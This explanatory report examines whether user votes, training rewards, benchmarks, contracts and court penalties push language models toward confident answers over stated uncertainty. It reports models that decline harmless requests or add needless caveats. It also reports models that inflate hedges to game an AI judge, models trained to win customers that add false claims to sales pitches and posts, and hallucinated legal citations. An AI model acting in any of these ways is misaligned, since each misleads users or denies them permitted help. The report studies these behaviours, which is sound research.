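Confidence was associated with winning nearly as strongly as factual correctness was, and formatting was more strongly associated with winning than either. If every pair of responses differed in confidence, a score of 0.10 would mean that the more confident response won 55% of the votes.

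The penalty for expressing uncertainty may be larger than the score suggests, because scores are closer to 0 for traits on which paired responses seldom differ. If only a quarter of the pairs differed in how much uncertainty they expressed, a score of −0.05 would mean that the less certain response won 40% of the votes in those pairs.

These are correlations, so they don't establish that users voted for confidence itself. Confident responses may be correct more often, and users may have preferred them for that reason. The refusal category also combines "I don't know" with safety refusals, so there is no separate figure for abstention. A better test would show voters the same answer with and without a hedge.

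The votes can still influence what developers build. In 2025 Arena tested an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the public release. Findeis and colleagues found that the Arena version was almost always longer (0.97) and more enthusiastic (0.95), but only very slightly less likely to express uncertainty (−0.03). If Meta was tuning the model to win votes, it did so mainly through length and style.

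Developers can also replace human raters with AI, which may strengthen these preferences. In another set of ratings that Findeis and colleagues studied, an OpenAI model favored long and heavily formatted answers more strongly than human raters did, and experts favored them less than non-experts did. The team's published comparison covers the traits on which the raters differed most, and confidence isn't among them.

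### Rewarding a model for accurate confidence

The most direct remedy is to score a model's stated confidence as well as its answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. The reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term, known as the Brier score, penalizes confident errors and needlessly doubtful right answers.

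Suppose the answer has a chance p of being right.

1. The expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².
2. Its rate of change as q increases is 2(p − q). This is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, q = p.
3. Substituting p for q gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), which equals p².
4. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

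A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.20 on average if it claims 100% confidence and 0.36 if it claims 60%. Understating confidence also lowers the score. A model with a 90% chance of being right averages 0.81 if it claims 90% but only 0.65 if it claims 50%.

Both terms are necessary. If the reward depended only on the Brier score, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues see this as a risk in earlier methods, and under their formula such an answer receives zero reward.

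They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using questions from HotpotQA that require two paragraphs of evidence. They gave the model both paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest. The table compares the new reward with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, each with and without a written analysis of the model's uncertainty. Tokens are the pieces of text a model generates, and their number is a rough guide to running costs.

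| Reward | Written analysis | Accuracy | Calibration error | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 92 |
| Right or wrong | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 224 |
| With confidence score | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 113 |
| With confidence score | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 249 |

A model that always claimed 100% confidence but answered only 63% of the questions correctly would have the calibration error in the first row. Asking the model in that row to analyze its uncertainty more than doubled the length of its answers but barely reduced the error. The new reward removed most of the error, but it increased token use by 23% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Adding the analysis to the new reward removed most of the remaining error but made the answers 2.7 times as long as the originals.

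On six tests unlike the training data, the model trained with the new reward and written analysis was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one (56.2% against 53.9%). Its calibration error was much lower (0.21 against 0.46), but a model whose confidence is off by 21 points on average still isn't reliable. HotpotQA may also be an easy dataset for learning to express uncertainty, since the model can detect when evidence is missing.

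The method can reduce accuracy. For one version trained on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on unfamiliar tests was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for the new reward without the imitation step and 52.5% for the ordinary reward. They suggest that the extra step made the model lose some of its knowledge.

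Leng and colleagues instead corrected RLHF itself. One of their methods compares the reward model's score for each answer with a running average. High stated confidence increases the reward if the answer scores above the average and reduces it if the answer scores below. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the method uses the reward model's score to judge quality.

For Llama 3 answering CommonsenseQA directly, this reduced calibration error from 0.22 to 0.05, while accuracy fell from 77.5% to 77.0%. The corrected model's confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were right. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only 58% of the time, where 50% is chance. In this respect, the model resembled the one in Yona and colleagues' example that attaches the same confidence to everything.

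### Rewarding abstention without encouraging too much of it

The confidence reward doesn't train a model to abstain, because a guess with honestly stated confidence has an expected reward of p², where p is the probability that the guess is correct, and p² is never negative. Developers who want a model to say "I don't know" have to reward that response separately or withhold answers whose stated confidence is below a threshold.

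A separate reward can work well. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, it seems to have helped Qwen3-8B avoid many wrong answers while losing few right ones. This method needs no extra samples when the model is in use, and "I don't know" is usually shorter than an answer. But it doesn't calibrate the remaining answers, because the model attaches no confidence to them.

Other kinds of training can undo the benefit. AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues, measures whether models decline questions they shouldn't answer. Damani and colleagues cite its finding that models struggle with this and often get worse when trained to reason. This may be because reasoning training commonly uses the right-or-wrong reward.

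A developer can also overcorrect. Besides the constant abstention described earlier, a model may decline harmless requests or hedge statements it has good reason to believe. GPT-4's safety training sometimes had this effect, although the model was overconfident on factual questions. A test with only unanswerable questions would miss the problem, because a model that never answered would get full marks.

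Hedging can also become a way to score well. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images and guards against captions that overuse words like "possibly" to satisfy the AI judge. Each hedge above an allowance, which grows with caption length, cuts the reward by about 10%. This discourages constant hedging, but the penalty depends on the number of hedges, whether or not the doubt is justified. The Brier score is a better guide where a developer knows the right answers, because it penalizes doubt only when the model's confidence is too low.

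### Sampling several answers and other corrections

Developers can also estimate confidence without retraining the model by sampling several answers and checking how well they agree. Tao and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini had a calibration error of 0.48 on SimpleQA when they judged confidence from the model's ordinary wording. Telling the model to hedge when unsure reduced this to 0.34, and sampling reduced it to 0.26. On PopQA, sampling cut the error from 0.29 to 0.11.

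Sampling several answers to measure confidence doesn't change the accuracy of the answer the user receives. The model abstains more often only if the developer withholds answers when the samples disagree, as in the two-sample check that Kalai and colleagues tested. The drawback is that ten 92-token answers take 920 tokens, far more than the 249 that Damani and colleagues' trained model used for one answer with a written analysis.

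Taking a vote among the extra samples can improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues found that giving more weight to confident answers worked better than counting each answer equally. Repeating the uncertainty analysis without generating new answers improved calibration modestly.

A less demanding correction takes one extra query and doesn't change the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer appears to come from the user. They therefore moved the model's answer into the user's message and asked how likely it was to be right. This reduced calibration error by an average of 10 to 26 percentage points, depending on how they asked for the confidence.

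Fein and colleagues' correction applies to the reward model, so it adds almost nothing to a chatbot's running costs. They averaged the difference between the model's internal representations of hedged and plain answers, then subtracted that pattern before the model calculated its score. Average accuracy on a standard test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. When they applied the method to stated confidence, the correlation between the confidence one reward model favored and the correctness of its choices rose from 0.18 to 0.39, but a correction 50% stronger reduced it to almost zero. They didn't train a chatbot on the scores corrected for hedging, so the benefit to users is still unknown.

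### Whether a calibrated model must be less useful or more expensive

Xing's cost argument holds for methods that sample many answers, but not for training a model to state its confidence. On HotpotQA, using 23% more tokens achieved most of the improvement. The increase would be proportionally smaller for a long answer, since a confidence score is only a few tokens. Developers also have to pay for the training, but they already train their models with rewards, and these methods change only how they calculate those rewards.

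The loss of accuracy was also small in most of the experiments, at about one percentage point or less. But the experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the results may differ for the much larger models that companies sell.

Usefulness suffers when a model withholds answers. With the new reward and written analysis, the HotpotQA model was right 62% of the time. When one of its right answers was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence 69% of the time. If its developer wanted at most 20% of the answers it gave to be wrong, the model could answer only about 29 of every 100 questions, assuming the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. It would get 23 of those right and withhold 39 other right answers. If it instead answered all 100 questions and stated its confidence in each answer, users would get all 62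 right answers and some indication of which to check.

A calibrated model therefore doesn't have to be much less useful or much more expensive, if it expresses doubt instead of withholding every doubtful answer. But most of these methods produce a number, while OpenAI's Model Spec asks for conversational language by default, and models aren't good at converting one into the other. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of simulated predictions and asked them to choose phrases such as "very likely". The models usually chose the same phrases when shown the same data again, but the phrases often didn't follow the order of the underlying numbers. Supplying the exact figures didn't solve the problem. A developer who wants users to benefit from a calibrated number would have to show it to them or train the wording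 as well.

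## What AI companies and paying customers have done

AI companies appear able to afford to train models to express doubt, so whether they do it depends largely on how they expect customers to react. OpenAI's release notes record some of its decisions about ChatGPT's wording. Evidence about professional users comes from a legal benchmark, government contracts, court penalties and a refund. Some of these also show who pays when a model invents something.

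### Fewer caveats in ChatGPT

In March 2026 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the new version gives fewer refusals, caveats and disclaimers because users had complained that its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant, sometimes refused questions it could safely answer, or seemed "overly cautious or preachy".

OpenAI removed caution because users disliked it, but its main example involves caution about safety rather than doubt about facts. The change therefore matches Xing's prediction less closely than it first appears to. When a user asked for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot, GPT-5.2 Instant began by explaining that it wouldn't help anyone hit a real target at long range. GPT-5.3 Instant left out this statement and began with the physics. It still warned that its simple formula, which gives a range of about 845 meters, ignores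 air resistance, and that real arrows reach only 200 to 350 meters.

In another example, GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant both answered without hedging when asked about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball offseason. GPT-5.2 Instant wrongly named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which dates from the previous offseason. GPT-5.3 Instant correctly named Kyle Tucker's contract with the Los Angeles Dodgers and called it "the clear answer".

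OpenAI also reported fewer hallucinations. On questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance, the rate fell by 26.8% with web search and 19.7% without it. In conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it fell by 22.5% with search and 9.6% without. These are relative reductions, so a fall of 26.8% would turn a rate of 10% into 7.3%. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates or explain how much of the improvement came from better knowledge and how much from declining to answer. The second test covers only conversations in which a user noticed a problem, so a developer that relied on it alone would mostly fix errors that users can already see.

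According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in January 2026 the company shortened the time its GPT-5.2 Thinking model spends on a question at two settings, after observing that users preferred faster responses. OpenAI describes these settings as a balance between answer quality and speed, which it adjusts through ongoing experiments. Such experiments may give speed too much weight, because users notice speed immediately but often can't tell whether an answer is right.

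In mid-March, however, OpenAI cut back on teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which encourage the user to send another message. This suggests that the company doesn't keep every habit that might prolong a conversation. In August it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec and clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. These changes to its guidance don't show that ChatGPT became more candid.

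OpenAI's record is too mixed to show a company simply removing doubt to please its users. In 2025 it released a small model that abstained on more than half of the SimpleQA questions. It later cut caveats that users found irritating, while claiming better accuracy. The 2026 entries in its release notes don't report how changes in wording affected how many people used ChatGPT or kept paying for it.

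### A legal test that gives no credit for invention

Lawyers have more reason than most users to avoid invented facts. Harvey, which sells AI software for legal work, introduced a benchmark for it in May 2026. In each task, an AI agent receives an instruction and a client's documents and must produce work that a lawyer could review (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*).

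Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* applies the test to 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. Three AI models judge each piece of work against a list of criteria, and the score is the share of judges that find the work meets every criterion. In the current version, the score is zero if the work contains a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point.

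The table shows six of the leading entries, each at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% | $7.33 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% | $6.35 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 91.5% | 0.05 | 11.1% | $1.92 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 95.1% | 0.89 | 10.0% | $9.71 |
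| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% | $3.43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% | $39.84 |

The scores are low because one missed criterion is enough to fail a task. If a task had 30 criteria and an agent had an independent 95% chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them only 21% of the time.

Muse Spark 1.3 meets the largest share of criteria of any model in the top 15 but ranks tenth. It averages 1.68 material hallucinations per task. If these were spread randomly across tasks, only about 19% of tasks would contain none, so its score could hardly exceed 19% even if it met every criterion. The same calculation gives 97% for Astra for Law. A law firm that looked only at the criteria would choose Muse Spark and would then have to find the hallucinations itself.

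Artificial Analysis added the check because Harvey's research had found that invented material was one of the main factors affecting which pieces of work lawyers preferred. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, by contrast, members of the public were more satisfied with hallucinations than with refusals. Lawyers may differ because they can recognize an invented clause and know the harm it could do them. They were also comparing pieces of work, whereas participants in the other experiment sometimes got no answer at all. Harvey's research measured preferences, not purchases, and the company has a commercial interest in being seen as reliable.

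The test gives agents less reason to admit uncertainty than its strict rule suggests. Suppose an agent has met every criterion except one, which requires a fact it is unsure of. It fails the task if it leaves the fact out, but a guess with a 30% chance of being right gives it a 30% chance of passing. Unless the criterion asks the agent to point out the gap, guessing can only help. The rule does deter agents from adding invented details that no criterion requires.

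A second measure on the same page gives credit to work that misses one or two criteria if it has no material hallucination, so the agent does better to leave the doubtful fact out. A clearly labeled guess might also avoid the penalty, since it is less likely to mislead a reader, but Artificial Analysis doesn't list calibration among the things it scores.

The costs also don't suggest that buyers pay extra for reliability. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $1.92 per task and averages 0.05 material hallucinations, while Claude Fable 5.2 costs about 20 times as much and averages 0.75. The costs depend on each developer's prices and on how much text the model generates, so they don't measure what a law firm would pay. At these costs, a firm could choose a model with few hallucinations without spending more.

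Legal vendors were promoting reliability before Harvey's test. Magesh, Surani and colleagues note in *Hallucination-Free?* that some had promoted retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. These vendors expected lawyers to care about hallucinations, but promoting a method that helps a model find the right answer is different from offering a model that indicates when it hasn't found it.

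### Government contracts that ask for uncertainty

The US government has made acknowledging uncertainty a condition of selling it a language model. The Office of Management and Budget, directed by Russell Vought, sets policy for federal purchasing. In December 2025, its memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) required federal agencies to put two principles, ideological neutrality and "truth-seeking", into new contracts. The second requires models to be truthful and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

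The memo directs agencies to make these requirements material to payment, so an agency can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies also had to create a way for staff to report outputs that break the rules. The memo doesn't cover national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

The clause on uncertainty applies to gaps in the evidence. It does not cover gaps in the model's knowledge, which are a common source of doubt. For example, reliable information about a person's birthday may be complete and consistent, but a model may not have learned it. If the model confidently gave a wrong date, it would breach the general duty to be truthful, but the clause on uncertainty would not apply.

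Agencies may also struggle to tell whether a vendor complies. The minimum paperwork is a use policy, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users and a channel for feedback. An agency can ask for more, such as the model's instructions for responding when information is incomplete, or the model's honesty scores. The memo doesn't require any measure of calibration.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, raises the more basic objection that language models reflect patterns in their training text and have no mechanism for determining what is true, so it is unclear how they could meet the standard. This goes too far, because GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA were a good predictor of which questions it would have answered wrongly. But to withhold payment, an agency would still need an agreed test of whether a model had expressed enough doubt.

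The Department of Energy put the memo into effect in May 2026 with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a letter to its contracting officers. The letter adds a standard clause to contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase, except those for managing and operating the department's sites. The department also tells officers to include minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance.

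An accuracy threshold could work against the uncertainty clause. Suppose a contract requires 90 right answers out of 100, and two models can each answer 88 correctly without guessing. One guesses on the other 12, gets 3 right and passes with 91, despite giving 9 wrong answers. The other outputs "I don't know" for those 12 and fails with 88. The department could avoid this by deducting points for errors, as the net score does.

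These rules are only weak evidence that buyers value calibrated answers. They implement a 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that mainly targeted ideological bias, and they don't include higher payment for a better-calibrated model. A private contract with a bonus for calibration, or an insurer that charged less to firms using calibrated models, would be stronger evidence.

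### Who has paid for invented citations

Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about hallucinated material contained an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The total was 2,334 in late November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

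The quarterly figures have begun to fall, however. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and told Robert he doesn't think there are many cases "all things considered".

Part of the decline may be temporary. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 cases in the database on 12 October. By late November, the database had 150 more. Charlotin had logged only 117 cases for the whole fourth quarter, so some of the additions appear to be older decisions, and the counts for the latest quarters may still rise. Lawyers may also have started checking more carefully, or the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

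Most entries don't record a serious penalty. By Vaquill's count, 1,492 of the cases in October came from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction, and 158 included a sum of money. The median amount was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, including awards of legal fees.

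The table shows who bore the direct cost in four court cases that Vaquill describes and in a dispute over a consulting report.

| Case | Consequence | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | $5,000 | The lawyers |
| *People v. Crabill* (2023) | Suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days served | The lawyer |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) | $2,500 | The lawyer |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from the court | The lawyers |
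| Deloitte's report for the Australian government (2025) | Refund of over A$97,000 | Deloitte, with the client paying the rest of the fee |

In each case, the court penalized the lawyers who had relied on the invented material. Judges have complained that fake citations distract them from the merits of a case, so courts and opposing parties also lose time.

The developer is often impossible to identify. In 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, about 79%, the database lists the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". An error that nobody can trace to a product can't damage that product's reputation, so even a public court order may not harm the seller. Among the 117 entries that name a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, which may reflect these models' popularity more than their error rate.

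Deloitte wrote a report on the computer system that automates penalties in Australia's welfare program. The report contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment and references to academic papers that don't exist. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, credits a researcher with flagging the errors. Deloitte agreed to repay the final installment of its fee, but 1News (2025) reports that the firm didn't respond when asked whether AI had generated the errors.

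According to CFO Dive, the contract was worth about A$440,000, so Deloitte refunded roughly 22%. The department kept a corrected version of the report and maintained that its substance still stood. The refund gave Deloitte a reason to prevent such errors, but it doesn't by itself give AI developers a reason to make their tools more cautious.

Customers who have to pay for errors can check everything a model produces instead of looking for one that admits doubt. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that firms should review AI output as if an intern or new hire had prepared it. Vaquill recommends checking every citation against a primary source, whichever tool produced it.

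Such a rule reduces the commercial value of expressing uncertainty, because a warning saves little time for a lawyer who has to check every citation anyway. Customers can also buy the checking separately. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin advertises an automated reference checker that he developed from the database. A firm that buys one may care less whether its main model expresses doubt.

### Models trained to win customers

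Market pressure could also make models less truthful, even if nobody intends it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to compete for customers, voters and social media users. The experiment had four steps:

1. A model received a real product description, a political candidate's biography or a news article, and wrote two messages based on it. Its instructions told it to stay truthful.
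2. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different personal backgrounds, commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred.
3. Training made the model more likely to write messages like the majority's choice. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.
4. The trained and original models competed on 1,024 new items for each task, and another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked their messages for false claims and other harmful content.

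The table gives the results for the second version of the training. A win rate of 50% would mean that training made no difference.

| Task | Model | Wins against the original | Messages with false claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
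| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as made of "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description didn't mention silicone. Like a hallucination in a chatbot's answer, this detail was specific, stated without doubt, and hard for the reader to check.

The headline figures make the effect sound larger and more consistent than it was. El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from versions of Llama trained in different ways. The sales figure means that Llama won 56.3% of its contests after the simpler training. The rise in deceptive marketing followed the other training and amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and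 in two of those runs it found the same share to be misleading before and after training.

The election figures also combine results from different models. The 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation reported with it is Qwen's. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain with 188.6% more disinformation, come from one model and one training method. The other model, Llama, made fewer false claims on the social media task after training.

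El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and other demographic details. The trained models still won more often, and misleading sales pitches rose by an average of 18%. But election disinformation did not increase on average, so the effect of competition on deception depended on the task and the audience.

A check with human raters supports the gain in sales appeal. Participants compared product descriptions from the original and trained Llama models and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. However, they didn't spend any money or receive products they could check against the descriptions.

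The simulated customers couldn't discover an error later or stop buying, so deception had no delayed consequences. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, which might reduce the effect. Training could also change a message's style as well as its claims, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from false claims and how much from a more confident tone. In Qwen's sales pitches, false claims rose while the win rate hardly changed, which suggests that deception isn't always what wins customers.

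### Why usage figures don't settle the question

Comparing the sales of leading models with their hallucination rates is a poor test of whether customers reward confident answers. A model can sell well despite its hallucinations because it is better at coding, costs less or comes with software that a company already uses. A very small model can also have a low hallucination rate because it declines nearly every question, and if it sold poorly, that wouldn't mean customers disliked its caution.

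Usage is especially hard to interpret because AI companies can switch users from one model to another. OpenAI says it automatically moved existing conversations to newer models when it retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026. ChatGPT also switches paying users to a smaller model when they reach certain limits. In both cases, a model gains users who did not choose it, and counting them does not measure whether they like its tone.

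Releases also combine many changes. GPT-5.3 Instant had fewer caveats, better web answers, fewer hallucinations and a different conversational style. If subscriptions had risen that month, nobody outside the company could have told which change was responsible.

A field experiment could separate these effects by randomly assigning customers to versions of a model that differ only in how they express doubt. None of the AI studies described above ran such an experiment and measured purchases or renewals.

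The experiment would need about 15,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in renewals from 90% to 89%, which is a small number for a popular chatbot. OpenAI already runs experiments on thinking time, and it tested the flattering version of GPT-4o on a small share of users before releasing it. The same methods could test hedging, provided the experiment ran long enough for users to discover some of the errors.
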